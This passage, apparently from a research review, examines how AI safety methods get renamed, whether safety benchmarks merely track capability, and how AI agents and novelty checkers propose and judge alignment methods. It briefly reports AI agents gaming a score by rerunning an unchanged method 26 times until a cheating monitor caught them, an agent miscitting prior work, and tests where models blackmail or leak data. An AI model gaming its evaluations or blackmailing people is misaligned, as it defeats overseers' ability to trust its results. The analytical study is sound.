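Some readers defended reinvention in general. People don't see every consequence of what they already know, so a new description can lead them to a conclusion they would otherwise have missed. Working something out again also teaches a researcher how to solve similar problems. In the interview with Filan, Casper gave the example of Turing machines and the lambda calculus. They are equivalent descriptions of computation, and computer scientists probably learned more from having both. Casper doubted that the safety community's new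 terms had brought similar benefits.

Another reader argued that a critic with hindsight can find a precedent for almost any paper. This is a serious problem for literature tracing, because the critic already knows which idea became important and can search decades of papers for anything like it, while ignoring everything else those papers proposed. Groups often work on the same topic, but they much more rarely do the same technical work.

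Casper also chose the cases to illustrate an argument, and how close a match must be is a matter of judgment. None of the four is paired with an earlier procedure that matches it step by step, as evolution strategies matched harmony search. The cases are much better evidence for Casper's complaint that the community made too little use of outside work than for a charge of relabeling.

### One intervention with several names

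The methods that researchers use to test causes inside a network are easier to compare, because their steps can be written as formulas. To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe detects, researchers change the activation and watch the output. Let $H(b)$ be the value that one component takes when the model reads prompt $b$. Let $f(a, h)$ be the model's output on prompt $a$ when researchers force that component to take the value $h$. The basic experiment computes

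$$f(a, H(b))$$

For example, $a$ might be the question "Which city is the Eiffel Tower in?" and $b$ the same question about the Colosseum. If copying the component's activation from the run on $b$ into the run on $a$ changes the answer from Paris to Rome, the component carries information that determines the city.

In 2020 Vig and colleagues used this operation to trace gender bias through a language model and called it causal mediation analysis. The same year, Geiger and colleagues used it to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, and it became known as an interchange intervention. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used it to locate factual knowledge and called it causal tracing. Many researchers now call it activation patching.

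| Name | Prompt $a$ | Source of the inserted value | What researchers check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis (indirect effect) | Original prompt | Altered prompt | How far the output moves |
| Interchange intervention | Any prompt | Any other prompt | Whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts |
| Causal tracing | Prompt with noise added to the subject | Intact prompt | Whether the correct answer returns |
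| Activation patching | Any prompt | Usually another prompt | How the output changes |
| Causal scrubbing | Any prompt | Prompts that a proposed explanation treats as equivalent | Whether the output stays the same |

The first four rows describe one operation in different experiments. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention as earlier names for activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating "interchange intervention" and "activation patching" as synonyms. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes that patching and tracing build on "the same interventional logic" as mediation analysis.

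Usage still varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also counts replacing an activation with zero, an average or random noise as activation patching, although those replacements don't come from a second prompt. "Path patching" is used even more loosely, since one well-known paper gave the name to a simplified version of what others call path patching.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the same operation in a more elaborate test. Suppose a network reports whether a number is even, and someone claims that a certain component detects this. Researchers could test the claim with an interchange intervention by running the network on 4, inserting the component's activation from 7, and expecting the answer to change to "odd". With causal scrubbing, they would insert the activation from another even number, such as 6, and expect no change. They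 would also replace all activations that should be irrelevant if the claim is true with activations from random inputs. If another part of the network detected even numbers instead, this step would disrupt the network's answers.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions can give different results for the same explanation. If every detail of every activation matters under an explanation, causal scrubbing has nothing to replace, so the explanation always passes. Causal scrubbing can also treat a component as several copies, one for each route through the network, and give each copy an activation from a different input. This combines more inputs than an ordinary interchange intervention can, so an explanation may fail causal scrubbing but pass the interchange test. Geiger and colleagues describe both methods in one mathematical framework, but this shows only that the methods are related.

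When a reader asked about causal scrubbing's resemblance to Geiger's work, one of the method's developers replied that the team had known that work well and considered it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in the original post. Another researcher listed four differences between the methods but called them different implementations of "fundamentally the same idea". A newer paper by Geiger's group then removed some of those differences. After studying both methods closely, however, the same researcher realized they had overestimated the similarity at first, because the remaining difference in the interventions mattered more than it had seemed.

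### A name that separated two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, cite activation patching as an example of how credit can be misattributed. In a popular 2022 guide, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda attributed the technique to Meng and colleagues, although both Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had applied it to neural networks two years earlier. The guide also classed activation patching as "mechanistic" interpretability but put the paper by Meng and colleagues outside that category.

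Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The strictest covers only research into the causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are social, with one covering the work of a particular community of researchers and the other covering the whole field of interpretability.

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image classifiers. Saliency maps were the dominant method in that field, so tracing circuits was a new approach. But researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying neurons, attention patterns and probes since about 2016, and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. When the mechanistic researchers turned to language models in 2021, they were continuing that work, though many didn't know it.

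The two groups also published in different places. NLP researchers used academic conferences, while most mechanistic research until mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums or circulated in private chat groups. Some people in the alignment community opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

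A newcomer who started there would have missed some useful warnings. Around 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported a closely related problem with SAEs trained on random networks.

Once mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were "reinventing" or "rediscovering" older tools. Most of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are social media posts, which are better evidence of frustration than of actual repetition. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also reports the opposing view that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight into models than the older methods had.

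### How separation affects relabeling

Separate research communities make relabeling more likely because people search for earlier work using the words they know and show their drafts to colleagues who have read the same papers. If the precedent has another name and appeared at another conference, probably nobody involved will recognize it.

Two research communities that rarely interact may be doing different work, so their separation doesn't prove that one repeated the other's ideas. Relabeling also happens within a single community. For example, Dr. GRPO and RLOO both come from research on training language models, and their advantage estimates are the same up to a constant factor.

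Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller examined who writes papers with whom, though their study is sometimes mistaken for an analysis of citations. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They labeled each paper by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list, and each author by the labels of their papers. They then linked co-authors, excluding anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

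Of the links between authors, 83.1% joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, about half of the links would be within the same group. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

Part of this separation comes from the method. The study labels authors by their papers, so writing a paper together pushes two people toward the same label. By its definitions, a "pure" safety author and a "pure" ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have changed at least one of their labels. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it ignores who wrote what. The cross-links in the 83.1% figure must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who made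 up 51% of the network.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasize how few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the fields.

The study is reasonable evidence that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together, though it probably understates how often they do. It can't show whether they read each other's papers, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. They measured co-authorship because they consider citations a noisy signal, but citations would be more informative about relabeling. The sample also leaves out forums and preprints, where much safety research first appears.

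### Closer contact since 2023

The interpretability communities have moved closer since Casper's critique. The organizers of a 2023 NLP workshop invited mechanistic researchers to a panel on the divide. Geiger and Lawrence Chan, lead author on causal scrubbing, were both organizers of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Goodfire and Anthropic planned a meeting of academic and industry researchers in August 2025, and Potts (2025) wrote the discussion paper *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for it.

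Researchers from both traditions have also written surveys together. Casper, Nanda and Geiger co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They discuss the disputed meaning of "mechanistic" and connect polysemantic neurons to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, the kind of link Casper had found missing. A survey like this gives newcomers the older names to search for, but it can't ensure that they search for them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded in 2023 that mechanistic researchers' growing interest in general machine-learning conferences had not extended to the specialized NLP venues.

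## Checking whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Baselines, ablations and null controls all compare scores, so they can't show whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Suppose a benchmark for honesty consists of factual questions. More capable models will answer more of them correctly, whether or not they are more honest. A method that only increases a model's factual knowledge will then beat a well-tuned baseline in every rerun and look like progress in honesty.

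*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements, intentionally or not. The paper connects this practice to the "jangle fallacy", the belief that two things must differ because they have different names. Safetywashing leads people to make this mistake about what a test measures, just as relabeling does about methods.

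### The capability correlation

To find out which safety benchmarks have this problem, Ren and colleagues first made a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled the columns to have the same average and spread.

They then ran PCA on the table to find the direction along which the models differed most. That direction gives each test a weight, and a model's capability score is the weighted sum of its results. This score captured 71% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

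Finally, they ran the models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability scores. This correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ models without ties, it equals

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

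where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness test (%) | Jailbreak resistance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 40 | 62 |
| B | −1 | 48 | 80 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| D | 1 | 60 | 71 |
| E | 3 | 71 | 66 |

On the truthfulness test, only B and C are out of order. Each is off by one rank, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and the correlation is $1 - 2/20 = 0.9$. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), $\sum d^2 = 18$ and the correlation is 0.1.

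If a team trained model B on more text until it was as capable as D, its truthfulness score would probably rise from 48% to about 60%. The team could call this honesty training, and the higher truthfulness score would seem to confirm it, though the jailbreak score would not.

### Findings from the 2024 models

Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability.

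| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
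| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

The "half" depends on which benchmarks were included and how those with several parts were counted, so it is not an estimate for safety benchmarks in general.

WMDP's safety score is the reverse of accuracy on a knowledge test, so more capable models do worse on it. Ren and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for safetywashing, but the score correlates with capability as strongly as the ETHICS score does, only in the opposite direction. A method that damaged all of a model's knowledge would raise its WMDP safety score, so researchers studying unlearning also need to report the model's general knowledge.

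Two halves of one benchmark can correlate very differently with capability. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as which of two patients, one slim and one obese, has recently had healthy habits. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't include the answer, and the model should decline to guess. In the other half, the text includes the answer, so the question tests ordinary reading comprehension. The correlation with capability was −0.37 for the ambiguous half and 0.77 for the other. BBQ included the second half for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

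The choice of formula can matter just as much. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If a model always gives the same confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time, its simplest form is

$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Only the first term in the Brier score's decomposition measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims certainty is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.10. Across the chat models, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20. The latter correlation was 0.48 on another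 dataset, so using only the first term doesn't always remove the link with accuracy.

### Newer models

The most capable models in the 2024 study included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far behind current ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole analysis since, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues had examined GPQA as a safety benchmark because its creators proposed it for research on supervising stronger models.

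One of the four, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe records of an agent's actions. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16, so how closely R-Judge tracked MMLU depended on the choice of score.

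F1 also had a more basic fault. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has precision $\pi$ and recall 1, which gives

$$F_1=\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Including simple baselines with the benchmark, as AxBench does, would have made this obvious.

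Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. After they added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16. For jailbreak resistance, it went from 0.08 to 0.34. Either change could be due to chance, but a benchmark's correlation with capability shouldn't be treated as permanent. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about ANLI, a language test built to fool the best models of its time. It may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82.

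### Objections to the capability correlation

Improving a model's general capabilities can solve some safety problems. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whether or not the work is called safety research. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but conclude that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain as models improve. That is advice about priorities, and a benchmark can still be valid when its scores correlate highly with capabilities.

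The objection also depends on the benchmark measuring the problem. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and most leading models lied fairly often despite high scores on truthfulness benchmarks. Newer models do not reliably behave better either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misconduct became less common in five families and more common in four, rising by almost 23 percentage points for Grok.

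A second objection is that a correlation across models is weak evidence about a single method. The 26 models differed enormously in capability, but a new method applied to one model may leave its capability unchanged. If training raised model B's truthfulness from 48% to 60% and its capability score stayed at −1, the correlation of 0.9 would be no reason to dismiss the gain. Ren and colleagues agree that the Brier score can fairly compare calibration methods on a single model, but they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark is popular. For example, early work on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. Measuring capability before and after applying a method would address most of this concern.

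The third objection is that a low correlation may only reflect noise. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin flip would be useless, but its scores would not correlate with capability. Real benchmarks can come close to this. Ren and colleagues found that scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests agents' behavior in text games, hardly varied between models, so small random differences could change the ranking. If two runs of a benchmark correlate at only 0.25, a true correlation of 0.8 with capability will appear as about $0.8\times\sqrt{0.25}=0.4$, which is the cutoff for "low".

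Testing too few models adds more noise. With five models, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation of 0.9 or higher once in 24 tries on average. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between MMLU and R-Judge's measure of correctly passed records with their first nine models, but it fell to 0.16 with 20. They also saw an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared with 18. The 2024 study used more models, but many came from the same few families, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

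### Construct validity

A safety benchmark that doesn't measure capability may still measure something other than safety. Social scientists use the term construct validity for the extent to which a score supports claims about the concept it is supposed to represent. One check is whether a test agrees with other tests of the same concept (convergent validity), and another is whether it agrees less with tests of different concepts (discriminant validity).

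AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, passes the first check. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and scores on a separate jailbreak test. Noise alone would be very unlikely to produce a correlation that high, although the 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97).

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both checks to 39 safety and 17 capability benchmarks, using 53 models. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. They may all still be valid, since two tests can define bias, for example, in different but reasonable ways. But a developer can't treat the result of one test as the model's level of bias. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, which fits the 2024 result for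 BBQ's reading-comprehension half. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

Features unrelated to safety can also predict a benchmark's labels. In MSSBench, a model sees a photograph and a request and must judge whether the situation is safe. Asking for camera settings to photograph a train is harmless if the photographer is above a rail yard but dangerous if they are on the track. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) found that ignoring the scene and answering "unsafe" whenever the picture's longer side exceeded 640 pixels gave the right answer 82.3% of the time. This rule matched or beat six of seven commercial models. It worked because the safe photographs came from a standard collection and the unsafe ones came from the web.

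The models probably weren't using image size as a shortcut. On 88 pairs of photographs matched for size, the commercial models still scored between 67% and 92%, while the rule based on size alone fell to 50%. But because that rule scored 82% on the original test, a model's score of 80% there is much less impressive.

Barrios and Barrios also found that a model can recognize a danger without mentioning it. Two small models compared 150 pairs of scenes, one dangerous and one safe, and each rated the dangerous scene as riskier in at least 92% of them. When the researchers asked only the user's question, one model flagged a risk in 55% of the dangerous scenes and 45% of the safe ones, and the other did so in about a quarter of each. The score for recognizing danger was therefore a poor predictor of whether a user would get a useful warning.

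Many benchmark papers don't address such questions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of alignment concepts such as harmlessness often are. The reviewers agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

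### The review of 210 safety benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues studied safety benchmarks specifically in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, first posted in January 2026. They searched major machine-learning, language and AI ethics venues, along with preprints, for papers that mentioned "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", then checked the abstracts by hand. They analyzed the benchmarks in batches and found no new patterns after 160, but continued to 210 to make sure.

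This is a sensible way to find out what kinds of faults exist, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Does not distinguish levels of severity | 174 | 83% |
| Tests only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
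| Tests single exchanges, not longer interactions | 143 | 68% |
| Does not spell out which risks it covers | 138 | 66% |
| Does not base its definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 131 | 62% |

Some of these features are faults only for certain purposes. For example, a fixed set of questions about known risks is a good way to compare two versions of a model, but a poor basis for calling either one safe. Failing to say which risks a benchmark covers is harder to defend. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguished levels of severity, only 14 gave a principled reason for their scale.

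Pass-or-fail rates can also hide large differences in how often users encounter a problem. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (81%) and requests involving violence or extremism (85%). Yu and colleagues multiplied each failure rate by how common such requests were in a collection of real conversations. Sexual content made up 5.9% of requests and violence or extremism 0.8%, so the expected failures were about 1.2% and 0.12% of all requests, a tenfold difference. (A table in their main text swaps the two categories.) The calculation covers only frequency, and a rare failure involving extremism could still do more harm than many involving sexual content.

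## Counting repeats among proposed safety methods

Researchers usually scrutinize a method or benchmark because it is popular or looks suspicious, so these cases can't show how often safety methods repeat earlier ones. Measuring that would require drawing a random sample of proposed methods and tracing each one to its closest predecessor. Nobody seems to have published such a study for alignment research.

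*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) has a similar design but a different purpose. It describes a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas (RLHF, safety evaluation, interpretability and robustness). Two people code each paper for good research practices rather than for earlier versions of a method. Papers did best at stating their limitations openly, while none of the RLHF or interpretability papers evaluated the worst case. A sample of 30 would include about eight papers per area, and finding none among eight is compatible with a true rate of up to about a third.

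### Methods proposed by AI agents

The largest partial count covers methods that AI agents proposed. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that produced 1,601 methods for ten alignment failures, such as deception and power seeking. The work came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and a later version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

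For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature and wrote a short recipe for every method they found. Five other agents then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, wrote up a method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed.

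Before any training, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper without results. The paper cited at least five earlier works, compared the method with them, and gave the training objective, the data and the settings. An AI monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper. The system then froze the paper and later posted the same text with the score, so an agent couldn't change what it had claimed was original after seeing which methods had worked.

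For most failures, the proposed methods were very similar. For sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that goes back to a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Across all ten failures, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference optimization.

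The agents could read one another's results and extend the leading code, so they were not working independently. Even teams that started from different ideas soon converged. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of a team's five agents a different idea from a human researcher. They measured diversity on a scale from 0 bits, if all recent methods belonged to one family, to 3 bits, if the methods were spread evenly over eight families. Teams given different ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams that shared one idea started at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both ended up near 0.4 bits.

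The 1,601 methods therefore represent far fewer separate attempts, and some were exact copies. A cheating monitor caught agents rerunning an unchanged method 26 times to try to get a higher score by chance.

### Following earlier work openly

The 98% figure is not a rate of relabeling, because an agent that openly builds on a published approach doesn't present that approach as new, even if the agent changes little. In one of the sycophancy papers, for example, the agent called its method "Counterfactual-rebuttal DPO", credited Rafailov and colleagues with the training objective, and claimed only a new way of building the preference pairs.

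The methods in the 98% also differ from the one in the 2023 paper, in which Wei and colleagues used supervised training on simple synthetic examples. Chen and colleagues first described the newer methods as "following" Wei and colleagues, and later changed this to "building on". When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised training, with any data they could generate, the best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. The best result rose to 18.7% when agents could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restrictions. The best unrestricted method also steered the copy's activations away from sycophancy before the model learned from it. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the added parts mattered.

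For deception, the best agent and the best human researcher had the same core idea, which was to train a model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a plain question. The human used the established name, "consistency training", while the agent called its version "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". A reader would not guess from the names that the methods were related. But the agent cited earlier work on consistency training and wrote that its method extended it, so this is not relabeling either. The agent also added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true.

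The same example shows the limits of requiring citations. The agent gave the wrong title and year for the consistency-training paper. It also left a study by Irpan and colleagues out of its related work, though the human cited it. That study had already tested consistency training against sycophancy on the same small model. Chen and colleagues don't describe checking whether each paper cited its closest precedent, so some of the 1,601 may be relabeled after all.

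### The AI judge's rubric

Chen and colleagues also had AI judges give some methods two novelty scores from 1 to 100. The judges searched the web, named the papers they compared each method with, and looked for earlier work that would count against a high score. They considered only the core training mechanism, ignoring its complexity, its performance and whether anyone had applied it to the problem before.

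| Score | Dissimilarity from published work | Surprise to a researcher who knows the literature |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Essentially identical to a published technique | The field's default method, unchanged |
| 21–40 | A close variant with minor changes | An obvious combination of standard techniques |
| 41–60 | Related, but with a substantial part or combination that no single earlier method has | A sensible adaptation that is not immediately obvious |
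| 61–80 | Most parts, or the training signal, have no close counterpart | A combination most researchers would not try, or a new component |
| 81–100 | No close analog | A training signal that a search does not turn up |

Chen and colleagues emphasize novelty scores for surprise, but dissimilarity is more relevant to relabeling. An obvious method can still be new if nobody has tried it.

| Proposal | Sycophancy: dissimilarity | Sycophancy: surprise | Power seeking: dissimilarity | Power seeking: surprise |
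|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human idea | 34 | 36 | 41 | 41 |
| Agents' best method | 47 | 39 | 47 | 42 |
| Agents' best method, novelty required | 57 | 64 | 69 | 66 |

On the judges' scale, the human idea for sycophancy was a close variant of a published method, but neither of the agents' ordinary winning methods was. However, gaps of a few points mean little, and researchers had submitted only one idea for power seeking. In a larger comparison covering seven failures, the average scores for human ideas, typical agent ideas and winning agent ideas all fell between 33 and 45. Counting repeats would require knowing how many individual ideas scored below 20, which averages can't show. The judges and agents were all Claude models, and the account of the scoring includes no comparison with human ratings.

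For the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues let agents train a method only if a judge rated its surprise above 60. The winning method for sycophancy closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% without the requirement. For power seeking, the figure was 41% either way. In a separate audit, one AI model tried to draw bad behavior out of another over several turns. There, the more novel method was much safer for power seeking but worse for sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

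The gain on the sycophancy benchmarks may be luck, because Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same setup could differ widely. The higher novelty scores are also somewhat doubtful, since agents could resubmit a rejected proposal without limit. If a judge approves a proposal one time in ten, the chance of at least one approval in ten independent attempts is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

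### How novelty checkers search and compare

Most systems that generate research ideas check them for novelty to help decide which ones deserve computing time. The check first looks for similar papers and then compares them with the idea. The simplest checks count shared words. Others convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and select the papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's. A language model usually makes the final comparison, and in some systems it also runs the searches. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) warns that the same idea may receive contradictory ratings when phrased differently.

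Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven existing checks and introduced their own, ClaimNov, which works much like a part-by-part comparison. It splits a proposal into a few claims about the problem, method, resources or results, and finds the most similar claims in earlier papers. A language model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (completely). With these ratings in descending order $e_1, e_2, \dots$, the coverage of the claim is

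$$a=\frac{e_1+\tfrac12 e_2+\tfrac14 e_3+\cdots}{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots}$$

and its novelty is $1-a$. If one earlier paper covers a claim completely and the other papers are unrelated, the coverage is only about one half. That suits a measure of how crowded a topic is, but a single precedent is enough for relabeling. ClaimNov partly avoids this problem because a stronger language model reads the matches themselves before making the final decision.

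To test the checks, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 95 recent papers as new-looking proposals, with four levels of disguise. They placed each original paper in a pool of up to 20 and ran every check, then removed the original and ran the checks again. They also used 400 AI-generated ideas that had no match in earlier papers but shared at least one contribution with later ones. A good check should reject the disguised papers and accept these ideas. The table shows five of the existing checks and ClaimNov.

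| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Ideas from later papers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (AutoResearchClaw) | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5 |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52 |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8 |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5 |

The check by Si and colleagues caught every disguised paper mainly because it rejected nearly everything. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did far better, with no statistically significant difference between them once the analysis accounted for related test cases. When Liu and colleagues made ClaimNov reject any proposal with at least one old central claim, it caught all 380 disguised papers but also rejected 57% of the ideas from later papers. Good new ideas usually contain old parts, so one matching part is weak evidence that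 a method is a repeat.

This test was easier than tracing a real precedent because the original was always in a small pool, which removed the need to search the whole literature. The same model also wrote and judged the disguises.

Another test used 160 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, each with a contribution that a reviewer had attributed to a particular earlier paper. ClaimNov ranked that earlier paper first among 20 candidates in only 21% of cases. Choosing the candidate with the most similar embedding found it in 37%, and guessing would find it in 5%. Reviewers can be wrong about precedents, but the result suggests that checkers are much worse at finding the precedent a person would name than at recognizing a disguised paper.

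Liu and colleagues found about 8,300 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023 that a language model flagged as containing this kind of objection. The complaint is evidently common, but that number is not a count of repeated methods. An objection may apply to only one of a paper's contributions, and the conference accepted 62 of the 160 papers anyway.

### Agreement with experts

Studies have reached very different results on whether AI judges agree with experts. In a comparison based on 25,139 expert ratings, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with scientists' ratings on any dimension. A model that could search for sources did best. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) gave experts and AI judges 50 pairs of research questions and asked which question in each pair was less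 obvious. Two experts agreed 60% of the time, but an expert and an AI judge agreed as little as 22% of the time. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would have agreed with the expert about a third of the time.

Newer judges may be better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas on six dimensions, including novelty. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and a smaller model's at 0.43. These figures are averages over all six dimensions, so agreement on novelty alone could be higher or lower.

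The way researchers calculate agreement can also favor the AI judge. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) tested a novelty scorer on 98 ideas. It compared the AI's scores with the combined score from several experts, but compared the experts with each other one pair at a time. A combined score contains less random error, so it is easier to agree with. If any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.41, one expert's ratings will correlate at about 0.53 with the average of three others. An AI judge that correlates at 0.42 with that average would seem to match the experts' 0.41, even though it agrees with the average less than an expert does.

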